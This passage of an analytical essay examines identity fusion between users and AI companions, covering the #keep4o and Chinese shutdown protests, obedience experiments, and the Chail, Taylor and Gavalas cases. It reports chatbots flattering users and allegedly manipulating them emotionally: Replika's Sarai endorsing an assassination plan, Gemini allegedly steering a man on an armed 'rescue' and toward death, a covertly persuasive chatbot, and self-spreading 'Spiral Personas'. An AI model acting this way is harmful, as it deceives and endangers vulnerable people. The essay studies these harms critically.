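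冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), an article based on interviews with more than ten users, reports that consumer complaint sites had received nearly 1,000 complaints by mid-August. Some users sued the platforms, although unverified claims about lawsuits and a possible reversal also circulated. Others boycotted the official method for moving their characters and gave bad reviews to the apps offered as substitutes.

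Many of these protesters denied that love played any part in their protest. They said they were not emotionally dependent on their agents and were defending their "digital intellectual property". 冷杉RECORD describes this as a deliberate way to sound more rational and win support from outsiders. Several interviewees had faced incomprehension or contempt when people found out about their companions, and one mother thought her daughter was delusional.

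If protesters leave out their bond with the AI because it embarrasses them, researchers who count stated reasons will underestimate how much it matters. The same could be true of #keep4o, where users objected to the stigma against people like them in 13% of the posts containing a demand. Wu warns that the reasons people give in posts are not necessarily their motives, and the Chinese campaign is a specific reason to take that warning seriously.

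But the property argument may be partly sincere. One interviewee spent three days adjusting a character's personality and voice, down to the way it ended certain words. 钛媒体's *豆包、千问，挥刀砍向数字生命* reports that users regarded the agents as their own property because they had put time and feeling into them, and that Chinese law had not yet settled who owns them. A user who says "I made this" might be making a legal claim, describing a bond, or both.

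More than one person told 冷杉RECORD that the agent had become an ideal partner or even "another self in a different dimension". This is the closest any of this reporting comes to describing oneness, but these are remarks to a journalist, and the article doesn't connect them to what those people did in the protests.

One interviewee shows that a strong bond need not lead to protest. Cheng Yu regarded an agent named Airui as her lover, and a month after losing him she was still so distracted that she cut her hand without noticing. Yet when she saw other users' anger online, she thought that nobody could fight a big company, and she said goodbye. She may have been attached to Airui but not fused with him, or she may have been fused but seen no point in resisting. Without a measure of fusion, the theory could explain either protest or acceptance, so her case doesn't count for or against it.

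### Simpler explanations

Perhaps these people were just customers defending a product they liked. Blake (2026) reported similar complaints in November, in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, with fans of that later model calling its replacement inferior and the change "painful". GPT-5.6 belongs to the same series as the model that #keep4o supporters had rejected as a poor substitute. People were also angry about the retirement of ChatGPT's older voices, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’*. Some of this anger may therefore follow any change to a familiar product, although people could also have formed new bonds with GPT-5.6.

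Dissatisfied customers usually look for another supplier or ask for their money back, but few #keep4o posts did either. Only 1.1% of posts with a demand asked for compensation or other redress. However, the sample would have missed people who quietly switched to a competitor, since they had little reason to use the hashtag. The consumer explanation fits the Chinese evidence less well, because those users were upset by a better product. A technology executive told reporters that some companion companies had faced furious users after installing a more capable model, because the character was no longer the same person to them.

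Attachment explains that reaction well, because people who rely on a companion for comfort want to keep it even if the replacement is more capable. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, says that existing research supports seeing #keep4o as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Users had described the newer models as "cold" and "soulless", and the paper tested whether they were less empathetic. Its title suggests that they weren't, but users might have noticed a real difference in tone, humour or caution and called it a lack of empathy.

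Attachment doesn't explain as well why supporters asked OpenAI to preserve GPT-4o even if nobody could use it, since a stored file can't comfort anyone. Fusion would explain why someone cares about the model's survival for its own sake. But supporters may have been asking for less because OpenAI had refused their other requests, and a preserved model might one day be made available again. They may also have acted out of moral conviction.

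Another possibility is that users objected mainly to how the companies made the decision. 吕 (2026), in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”*, reported that some users in China called the shutdown a blanket measure and suggested paid access or identity checks to keep out minors. OpenAI gave no notice when it withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and about two weeks' notice in early 2026, yet there were more posts the second time. This counts against the idea that surprise was the main problem. It doesn't rule out procedural injustice, because users still had no say, and the loss was permanent the second time.

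The protesters may also have been loyal to each other. In Lai's sample, the ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and in Wu's, the average account wrote almost ten posts. One supporter posted in October 2026 that after fourteen months "we are still here". People who first came because they missed a chatbot may have stayed for a community that didn't laugh at them. Their loyalty would then be to people rather than to an AI, and could reflect group identification or fusion with one another after a shared loss.

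Attachment, along with anger at having no say, explains most of what the posts contain. Some protesters may also have been fused with GPT-4o or with a persona they had built on it, and those who protested longest are the obvious people to study. But so far nothing in their behavior requires fusion to explain it.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

Researchers could offer protesters different remedies and see which ones they accept. The table gives rough predictions for people with only one motive, though users will often have several.

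| Main motive | An equally capable replacement | A fair vote that goes against them | Paying to preserve a system they can never use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer dissatisfaction | Accept | Still want a good product | No |
| Attachment | Accept only if it feels like the same companion | Still want contact | Unlikely |
| Procedural injustice | Still object to having had no say | Accept | No |
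| Identification with other users | Follow the community | Follow the community | Yes, if the campaign asks for it |
| Fusion with the system | Reject | Keep resisting | Yes |

The payment in the last column is the most informative because the user gets nothing back. The sacrifices protesters have made so far are more ambiguous. Cancelling a subscription saves money and is what any annoyed customer might do. 钛媒体 reported that some Chinese users said they would pay even a high price to keep their agents, but they would have been buying continued access. Researchers could separate fusion from loyalty to the campaign by keeping the offer and any payment private.

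Refusing to admit the system's faults would be another sign of fusion. GPT-4o's flattery is well documented, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it worse. Later that year, plaintiffs in several lawsuits accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions in long conversations. In its July statement, the coalition argued that the weights should be released because OpenAI had rated the model low-risk for cybersecurity, biology and autonomy, none of which concerns emotional manipulation. Campaigners of any kind choose the facts that help them, so this isn't evidence of fusion. Researchers could test for fusion better by adapting the comparison between a user's own companion and an unfamiliar chatbot, and asking supporters to judge the same examples of flattery with and without GPT-4o's name attached.

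People questioned after a loss may exaggerate how close they were, and a campaign can change how its members describe their relationship with the model. OpenAI has announced some retirements in advance, as it did with GPT-5.6. In the weeks before the next one, researchers could measure fusion, attachment, dependence and identification with other users, in a sample that includes people who have never posted about the model. Afterward, they could check who protested, who switched and who, like Cheng Yu, did nothing.

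## Does a close bond make users obey an AI?

A close bond doesn't seem to make users obey an AI, though researchers have barely tested this. In the most direct experiment, people who felt closer to ChatGPT were not significantly more likely to follow a costly rule it had chosen. People do follow chatbots' advice, sometimes to their regret, but a chatbot can also influence people who have only just started using it. None of these studies measured fusion. Fusion theory doesn't clearly predict obedience either, because acting for the sake of an AI can mean ignoring what it asks for.

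### Acting for Otto and doing what Otto says

Fusion theorists think of fused people as taking the initiative. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* defines fusion partly as a sense of "personal agency and responsibility toward the fusion target". According to Kristinsdottir and colleagues, fusion strengthens people's sense of agency. Obeying, by contrast, means leaving the decision to someone else.

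Devotion and obedience can lead to the same act. Suppose Otto tells Ruth that the company is about to delete it and asks her to copy their conversations. If she is fused with Otto, she will probably copy them, but she would probably have done so without being asked once she heard about the deletion. She already wants to help and learns how from the request. Her wish to help could still give Otto some power over her, because she depends largely on Otto to tell her what it needs. The fused Republicans who were most willing to persecute minorities if Trump advocated it may have relied on him in a similar way.

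If Otto instead told Ruth to delete her account and move on, she would do so if she were obedient. But if she were fused with Otto, she would have a strong reason to refuse, because deleting the account would destroy something she feels is part of her. She might decide that the company had tampered with Otto and that the real Otto would never say this.

Research on group identification partly supports this kind of loyal disobedience. *Voices of Loyal Members*, a paper about employees who speak up at work, describes the normative conflict model, in which strongly identified members are more likely than weakly identified ones to dissent when the group's behavior threatens its reputation. By analogy, Ruth might correct Otto's mistakes or report them to the company because she wants Otto to be better. But fused people are also inclined to deny that their group has done wrong, so she might not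 admit there was anything to correct.

Most of what chatbots tell people to do doesn't affect the chatbot's own welfare. If Otto advises Ruth to change jobs, Otto gains nothing when she does, so fusion gives her little reason to comply. If she does comply, it is more likely because she trusts Otto's judgment, wants its approval or no longer trusts her own judgment.

### An old argument about obedience

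Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people obey authorities they feel no bond with. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. In the best-known version, 65% went on to the strongest shock. Milgram thought they had entered an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes.

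Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue instead that people follow an authority when they identify with it and its cause. In their prison study, volunteers played guards and prisoners, and a shared identity helped the prisoners overturn the guards' authority. *Shock Treatment* describes a test of this theory. Present-day observers read about the variants of Milgram's experiment and estimated whom participants would have identified with. The more a variant seemed to encourage identification with the experimenter, the more people had obeyed. But these estimates were guesses made long afterwards, because Milgram never measured identification.

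Critics point to cases that identification with the experimenter doesn't seem to explain. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* notes that 62.5% obeyed fully in one variant, although the observers thought it encouraged more identification with the victim than with the experimenter. It also cites a study in which people obeyed just as often when the researchers described their work as a commercial marketing test as when they described it as science. The role of identification in obedience to humans is therefore still disputed, and there is even less evidence that fusion plays a role.

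### A pointless rule from ChatGPT

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people would follow an AI's rule when they had nothing to gain from it. Each of 977 US participants saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could press "Stop" at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus. This took 12 seconds, so following the rule cost at least $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

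The researchers told 487 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and told 490 that another user of the recruitment site had chosen it. The two groups followed the rule at almost the same rate, 64.3% in the ChatGPT group and 63.9% in the human group.

Participants also rated how close they felt to ChatGPT and to a stranger who used the same site, on an 11-point version of the IOS, which measures closeness with overlapping circles. The average rating was 3.86 for ChatGPT and 5.70 for the stranger. If closeness strongly affected obedience, more people should have followed the stranger's rule than ChatGPT's.

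Suri and colleagues then divided the people who had received ChatGPT's rule into those who felt closer to ChatGPT and those who felt more distant.

| | Closer half | More distant half |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rule | 66.8% | 61.7% |
| Would follow it if 0–20% of others disapproved of breaking it | 50.8% | 37.0% |
| Would follow it if 81–100% of others disapproved of breaking it | 81.6% | 66.3% |
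| Average guess of how many others followed it | 73.5% | 63.0% |

The difference in what people actually did could easily be due to chance (p = .283). But each half had only about 244 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The results are compatible with anything from about 3 percentage points less compliance in the closer half to about 14 points more.

Closeness did predict what people said they would do if they knew how others felt or behaved. Each extra point of closeness went with about two percentage points more compliance in these answers, which could also affect participants' pay. The closer half of participants was more willing to comply whatever others thought, but no more sensitive to their opinion. The gap between the two halves was about 14 points when hardly anyone disapproved of breaking the rule and 15 when nearly everyone did. The paper's abstract,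 however, says that closeness predicts how people condition their behavior on social expectations.

The paper's discussion associates closeness with higher compliance in general, but the one real decision doesn't establish that. Respect for rules, or a tendency to give high ratings, could explain the conditional answers more simply, without any bond affecting behavior. The closer half believed more strongly that people should follow rules in such situations, averaging 3.45 on a four-point scale against 2.89 for the other half.

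The experiment is also very different from Ruth's situation. Participants read one sentence saying that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and they didn't talk to it. Waiting didn't benefit ChatGPT, so even a fused participant would have had no special reason to wait. A closer test would have users' own companions set the rule for some people and an unfamiliar chatbot set it for others. Researchers could also tell some participants in each group that waiting would help preserve the companion. Fused users would be showing devotion if they waited only when it helped the companion, but waiting either way would look more like obedience.

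### Attachment style and AI advice

Advice leaves the decision to the person who receives it, so taking it is weaker evidence of obedience than following a rule. Psychologists often measure how far people move towards advice with the "weight of advice":

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Ruth guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 70 kg. Otto, an AI, says 80 kg, and she changes her answer to 74 kg. She has moved 4 kg of the 10 kg between her guess and Otto's, so the weight of advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if she ignored Otto and 1 if she adopted its answer.

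*Who Listens to AI?* (Shu, Jia and He, 2026) used this kind of task in two experiments. In the first, 196 participants completed a questionnaire about their attachment style, meaning how they generally feel and behave in close relationships. People with more attachment anxiety, which involves worrying about rejection, gave more weight to advice from an AI, but their anxiety made no significant difference to how much they used human advice. People high in attachment avoidance, who are uncomfortable with closeness, showed no clear preference for either source.

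In the second experiment, the researchers tried to put 248 participants in a secure, anxious or avoidant frame of mind before the same task, and the results were similar. This makes it more likely that anxiety itself affects how people use AI advice. The researchers suggest that anxious people find an AI appealing because it seems objective and cannot reject them.

But this doesn't show that people attached to a chatbot follow its advice. Attachment style describes how someone approaches relationships in general, and the advice was an estimate of a stranger's weight. An anxious person might use the AI's estimate because they have no relationship with it to worry about. To study Ruth, researchers would need to measure her attachment to and fusion with Otto, then compare how much the same advice influenced her when it came from Otto and when it came from an unfamiliar AI.

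Feeling understood by an AI may make people more inclined to ask it for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week trial, this feeling statistically explained much of a flattering AI's effect on whether people preferred its advice to that of friends and family. But people who ask for advice don't always follow it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) gave 400 people an AI's recommendation for investing a pension. The distance between their final choice and the recommendation depended mainly on how far from it they were at the start, and none of the experimental conditions changed how closely they followed it.

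### Attachment and authority in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of real conversations, examined about 1.5 million exchanges with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

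The researchers also rated attachment and "authority projection", or treating the AI as a superior whose guidance is definitive. The table combines their definitions with approximate rates published by Anthropic.

| Level | Attachment | Authority projection |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Pleasant routines, but independent self-worth (1 in 150) | Treats the AI as the expert on a particular subject (1 in 175) |
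| Moderate | A strong bond that replaces other relationships (1 in 450 to 500) | Regularly puts the AI's judgment above their own (1 in 8,500) |
| Severe | Identity "enmeshed" with the AI, as in "I don't know who I am without you" (1 in 1,200) | Explicit submission, as in "I submit to your wisdom completely" (1 in 3,900) |

Severe attachment to Claude was about three times as common as severe authority projection. Even if every conversation with severe authority projection also showed severe attachment, most conversations with severe attachment would not show severe authority projection.

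Severe attachment isn't fusion, though, and "I don't know who I am without you" sounds more like dependence. The category also combines enmeshed identity with strong attachment, so we can't tell from its rate how common enmeshment is on its own.

The authority category is mixed too. Most often, these users treated Claude as an expert or mentor. Others called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions, but some of these conversations were role-play. The classifier also flagged users who had made Claude call *them* "Master".

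In the conversations most relevant to obedience, users repeatedly asked Claude what to do and accepted its answers. Claude wrote complete messages for them to send to romantic interests, with instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours" before sending. Anthropic says that users gave up control voluntarily and that Claude complied instead of redirecting them. Anthropic has an interest in describing it this way, but the description fits the finding that Claude gave direct commands less often than it wrote scripts or made decisions for users.

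About 1 in 5,600 conversations contained evidence that a user had acted against their own values. Some regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

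Among conversations that already had at least moderate potential for such harm, evidence that it had occurred was more common at higher levels of attachment or authority projection. Both were more strongly associated with harm than dependence or general vulnerability were. This is the best evidence that a close bond and harmful compliance go together in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the bond causes the compliance. The study looked at conversations one at a time, so it could detect regret only if users told Claude about it, and attached users may be more likely to return and report it.

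Someone who sends a message and then says "it wasn't me" has probably deferred to the AI rather than acted from fusion with it. We would expect people who act from fusion to feel that the act was very much their own, even if it went badly.

### Influence without a bond

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) showed that a chatbot can change people's moral judgments without a long relationship. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral questions.

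If someone had rated an act above the midpoint, the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency. Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, the average rating of these acts fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the conversation and was 4.67 at the follow-up, though this result came from only 26 people. Ratings of the other scenarios did not change significantly.

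Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing, so a difference in liking can't explain the result. Teng and colleagues conclude that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them. The conversations were short, so people had little time to form an attachment or fuse with a chatbot.

A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. The neutral scenarios were a poor check for this because their ratings started near the middle on average. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers was inconsistent, so changing someone's moral judgment may not change what they would do about it.

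The participants changed their minds, but nobody told them to act, so this is evidence of persuasion rather than obedience. If Ruth adopts her AI companion Otto's opinion of her sister, a stranger might have adopted the same opinion after talking to Otto for a few minutes. Researchers studying companions therefore need to know how much an unfamiliar chatbot would have influenced Ruth before they attribute the change to her bond with Otto.

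### Projects led by a chatbot persona

Some users appear to have spent months on projects that their chatbots proposed. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), writer Adele Lopez looked for signs of this in hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. Lopez does not say how many of the account owners reported that an AI had "awakened", but most who did were using GPT-4o at the time. Many of these users posted long texts about consciousness and spirals, apparently written by the AI. Lopez calls these AI characters "Spiral Personas".

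Users often went on to start projects. They shared "seeds", prompts meant to produce similar personas on other people's accounts, and "spores", files that described a persona so that it could reappear in another chat or model. They also set up websites and online communities, published manifestos and campaigned for AI rights. Lopez called such projects "a very consistent development" in the first post, but CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up published in 2026, says that they occurred in about 30% of cases.

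One user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". Another said the AI became "the other hemisphere of your brain", which sounds like oneness. We might also expect a user who is fused with a persona to make a spore, since it protects the persona from deletion. But a user might instead make one out of curiosity, attachment or a belief that the AI could suffer.

Lopez argues that many of these relationships are parasitic, because the persona spreads while the user comes to believe false things. A commenter objected that the users might just be helping what they believed were sentient beings in trouble. The commenter said that describing them as hosts was like explaining Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity were common motives, but thought the AI had also given people an inflated sense of their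 own importance. Other commenters thought the AI had only reinforced what was already there.

These posts are useful observations, but we can't use them to estimate how often such projects happen or to explain why they do. Lopez searched by hand for accounts that fitted the pattern, so the 30% applies only to those accounts. Few complete conversations were available, so it is hard to know whether the AI or the user first suggested a project. In the few that Lopez found, users had often begun with a seed prompt, so they may have been looking for an awakening from the start.

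After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, about half the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting this material. If those users had been strongly fused with their personas, we might have expected them to become more active after the loss, as some GPT-4o supporters did. They may have been following a chatbot's suggestions and stopped when it no longer made any, but they may also have moved elsewhere or given up. Complete chat logs would help separate these explanations by showing who proposed each project, and whether the user ever refused a request or carried on without one.

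## What do users give up or risk for an AI companion?

Users most often give up time for an AI companion, and they seem to do so because they like the company rather than to benefit the AI. Some also feel torn between the companion and other people, or hide the relationship from their families. In a few documented cases users armed themselves or died, but delusion and suicidal crisis explain most of what happened better than fusion does. No one measured fusion in any of these studies or cases, and no one appears to have asked companion users directly what they would sacrifice for the AI.

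Fusion theory predicts sacrifices, which are losses that people accept for the target's sake. Suppose Ruth stays up until two in the morning because she is enjoying a conversation with Otto. She loses sleep, but not for Otto's benefit. If she stayed up to copy Otto's memories before the company deleted them, she would be making a small sacrifice. A survey that measured only lost sleep would treat the two nights as the same.

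### Money and time

Spending is weak evidence of sacrifice, because a subscription also buys the user continued access. Researchers have learned more about how much time users give up. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, who said that their conversations had gradually become longer and more frequent. One chatted from waking up until falling asleep. But participants also said they had become so invested because the companion was always available, took little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening other people.

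*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a study that followed users over time, uses a questionnaire that measures something closer to dependence. Users report whether they spend longer with their companion than they intended, whether they would become restless or irritable if they couldn't use it, and whether they think about how to free more time for it. Freeing that time means spending less on something else, but people also free up time for a video game without doing it for the game's sake.

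Losing time to chatbots seriously harms some users. In the 334 Reddit posts that University of British Columbia researchers studied for their work on chatbot addiction, users also described damage to their work and studies, according to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*. One user, who kept deleting and reinstalling the app, said, "The only thing that gets me excited now is the AI chats." This person was trying to stop, whereas people who make a sacrifice usually think it is worthwhile.

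### Other people and what they think

A user who gives up a human relationship to avoid hurting an AI could be making a real sacrifice for it. Some teenagers' accounts in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* come close to this. The chatbot's apparent emotions made an offline relationship feel like a possible betrayal, and some users felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or pursuing relationships with people. But a teenager could feel guilty and still pursue the relationship, so guilt alone doesn't show that they gave anything up.

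Users may also feel responsible because their companion keeps asking for care, though companions seem to vary in how much they demand. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one participant's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. When another participant told her companion that she would like to go out and talk to people instead, it replied that this might be good for her.

*New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children* (Petrova, 2025) reports on a study of commitment among 29 Replika users who described themselves as in a romantic relationship with their chatbot. Some had "married" their companions, and one woman was pregnant in a role-play. These would be enormous commitments between people, but role-playing them need not involve giving anything up. Some participants had a human partner who was emotionally or physically distant, so the chatbot may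 have provided closeness they lacked rather than replaced anyone. The effect on later relationships could be larger. One woman said that any future human partner should have a character like her Replika's.

The same study contains a better example of loyalty. When Replika's developers removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users blamed the developers and saw their companion as a fellow victim. One recalled the companion's past help and said, "I needed to be here for her and I did." This user describes having received support and then giving it when the companion seemed to be in trouble, which is roughly where we would look for reciprocal strength. But the user mainly gave patience, and a partner who was attached but not fused might have done the same.

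Users can also lose other people's respect. In *Digital Companionship*, about a third of ChatGPT and Replika users reported negative consequences, including shame about the relationship. A 32-year-old man said he would not feel comfortable telling his family and friends about his Replika because "They would think I am crazy." Keeping the secret protects his reputation. He would risk it for his companion if he defended the relationship openly, as some people who campaigned for withdrawn AI systems have done.

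### The Windsor Castle intruder

On December 25, 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika. Sarai had encouraged the plan, according to the BBC article *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years* (Lee, 2023). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that when Chail told Sarai he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "that's very wise".

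The order of events limits how much of this Sarai can explain. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. Chail said he mainly wanted to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He bought the crossbow on November 9 and joined Replika on December 2. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) raises the question of whether a chatbot can magnify a user's existing drive to harm someone. Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought Sarai might have had this effect on Chail.

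But Sarai also told Chail, on December 11, that his purpose was to live. He later told police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds and gave himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by the day of the offence. Chail believed that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot and that they would be together after he died. He was also depressed and expected the guards to kill him. He had seen or heard a female figure since childhood and told hospital staff that she and the app were the same person, so part of the bond began before he used the app.

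Fusion with Sarai explains very little of this. Chail did not think the Queen was a threat to Sarai, and killing her would not have helped Sarai. He told a psychiatrist that the hope of being with Sarai after death was quite a big motive, but he wanted that for his own sake. If he was fused with anyone, it was more likely with the people whose deaths he wanted to avenge, though one psychiatrist suspected that he had partly rewritten his journal to make revenge look like his motive all along. A long-held grievance, combined with psychosis and a wish to die, fits the court's findings much better than fusion with Sarai does. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital.

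### Alexander Taylor and "Juliet"

The public account of Alexander Taylor's death is less reliable because it comes mostly from his father, Kent, through the press. Taylor was 35 and lived in Port St. Lucie, Florida. According to the local television station WPTV, he was using AI to write a dystopian novel and had long conversations with a chatbot he called Juliet. His father said he had bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, and Futurism's *Suicide By Bot* reports that he was not taking medication.

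Taylor came to believe that someone had killed Juliet. He asked ChatGPT for pictures of her and, according to Futurism, got images of a murdered woman. *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (OECD, 2025), an automatically generated summary of news coverage, reports that he also threatened OpenAI's staff. On April 25, 2025, his father told him that the AI was just an echo chamber. Taylor hit him, his father called the police, and officers shot Taylor dead in a confrontation.

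This case comes closest to the combination of fusion and threat that researchers associate with violence. Taylor believed someone had killed Juliet, and he threatened the company that ran her. If he felt that Juliet was part of him, he would have experienced her death as an attack on himself. But people also threaten those they blame for the death of a wife or child, without feeling that they and the dead person were one. Once Taylor believed Juliet had been killed, grief from attachment would be enough to explain the threats, and his illness may explain the belief.

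Neither bond explains the confrontation with police very well, because confronting them could not have helped Juliet. The entertainment site Suggest reports that Taylor had told his father he wanted to die. He also told ChatGPT that he was dying that day and wanted to talk to Juliet, and the chatbot gave him details of crisis services. If that is accurate, a suicidal crisis better explains his last act, and the chatbot was not urging him on at that point. His father has notebooks containing hundreds of messages between Taylor and the AI, which might show whether Taylor wrote about Juliet as part of himself or as someone he loved and had lost.

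### The Gavalas lawsuit

In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, who had killed himself in October 2025 at age 36. No court has tested the family's allegations about Jonathan's conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini. In July, Google was still asking the judge to dismiss the case, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026).

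Jonathan turned to Gemini for comfort during a divorce and to talk about video games, his family's lawyer told the Associated Press (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). The family alleges that he came to believe Gemini was his conscious "AI wife", trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. In late September he went to the area armed, looking for a humanoid robot he expected to arrive by truck. The truck never came and he hurt nobody, but he died a few days later.

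The supposed threat to the AI is central to this case. The family alleges that Gemini convinced Jonathan he had been chosen to lead a war to free it from digital captivity, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*. If so, Jonathan, unlike Chail, was risking his life and other people's for the sake of an AI. Fusion could lead someone to take such a risk, but so could romantic love or the belief that a conscious being was held prisoner, since some people would try to free even a stranger.

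In the Jonathan Gavalas case, the most fusion-like words came from the chatbot. Beck reports in *The Rabbit Hole* that Gemini allegedly called the two of them "a singularity" and "a perfect union", but we can't tell from this whether Gavalas felt the same. In another alleged message, Gemini presented his death as the end of Jonathan Gavalas and the beginning of "us". That contradicts the definition of fusion, in which the personal self survives.

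The allegations describe Jonathan as depending more on instructions than on his own initiative. Gemini allegedly gave him the location and details of the truck. When the truck didn't appear, Gemini allegedly called off the mission, and he drove home. Later, he allegedly wrote that he was terrified of dying, and Gemini reassured him instead of telling him to stop.

Google says that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. In its motion to dismiss, Google added that Gemini once tried to end a conversation out of concern for his safety, and he replied that it had misunderstood him. Google's account and the family's could both be partly true, since a chatbot can offer a hotline in one message and continue a dangerous story in the next. If the family's account is right, Jonathan went to the airport because he was delusional and the chatbot urged him to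 go, and he died because of a suicidal crisis that the chatbot made worse. We couldn't tell from the published messages whether fusion also contributed.

### How fusion differs from delusion

Fusion is a feeling of union and doesn't require any false belief, whereas a delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Ruth could be fused with Otto and still know how a language model works, and someone else could believe that a chatbot is a captive mind without feeling fused with it.

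| | Fusion with an AI | Delusion about an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Why someone might take a risk | The AI is part of them and seems to be in danger | The belief itself calls for action, such as a rescue |
| If they accept that the danger was never real | The bond remains, but they have no reason to act | The reason to act disappears, and perhaps the relationship with it |
| Sense of self | They still feel like themselves | It may change, as when Chail thought he was becoming a *Star Wars* villain |
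| Antipsychotic treatment | Should not remove the bond | May weaken the belief |

Chail's case illustrates the last row. He had been upset at the prospect of losing Sarai, who disappeared only after he began taking antipsychotic medication. One psychiatrist disputed that Chail had been psychotic and thought Sarai was a fantasy he controlled. Hilliard replied that Chail should then have been able to bring her back whenever he wished.

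The two conditions can also occur together. Fused people seem to need a threat before they do anything extreme, and a delusion can provide one when no real threat exists. A chatbot that agrees with the user may then keep the delusion going. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen. The user expresses a fear, the chatbot validates it, and both messages stay in the conversation and shape the chatbot's next reply.

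Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. No people took part, so the simulation shows how a chatbot may adapt to a frightened user but not how a real user would respond. The researchers also think that a perceived personal connection was a key factor in the reported cases, though they acknowledge that such reports can't establish causes. They describe this connection as an emotional relationship, which may or may not involve identity fusion.

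### Why a fusion scale couldn't pick out dangerous users

If companies screened users for fusion and watched the highest scorers, even a very good test would fail to single out the dangerous users, because there would be so few of them. Suppose that 100 of a million users would act violently for their companion, and that a test flags 80% of those users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity). The test would flag 80 users who would act violently and about 50,000 who wouldn't.

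| | Would act | Would not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 49,995 | 50,075 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 949,905 | 949,925 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one in 626 of the people flagged would be dangerous. That is 16 times the average risk, which might interest a researcher. The test would also miss 20 dangerous people. If its specificity rose to 99.9%, it would still flag about 1,000 harmless people along with the 80 dangerous ones.

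The 100 is invented. Nobody knows the real number because, as *In a lonely world, AI 'companions' come with psychological risks* by You, Boerma and Koo points out, harm to users is not monitored systematically and impartially. The accuracy in the example is also generous, since fusion only loosely predicts even what people say they would do for a group. Researchers would also need many violent acts to check a test against, and they could not get them ethically.

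Users' messages about their plans are more specific than a fusion score, but they can still be hard to interpret. Chail told Sarai on December 5 that he was an assassin. Replika offered role-play, and Sarai suggested it four days later, so anyone reading the messages might have thought he was making up a story. A company that notices a warning sign may still not know how to respond. O'Brien reports that OpenAI banned a Canadian user's account in 2025 over violent activities and considered alerting the police. The user opened a second account and killed eight people in British Columbia the following February.

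Mistakes also harm the people wrongly flagged. If a company restricted the companions of 49,995 harmless users, many would lose a source of comfort. For any who were fused with their companions, the company's attempt to prevent violence would create a real threat to those companions.

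## What can a chatbot say that strengthens the bond?

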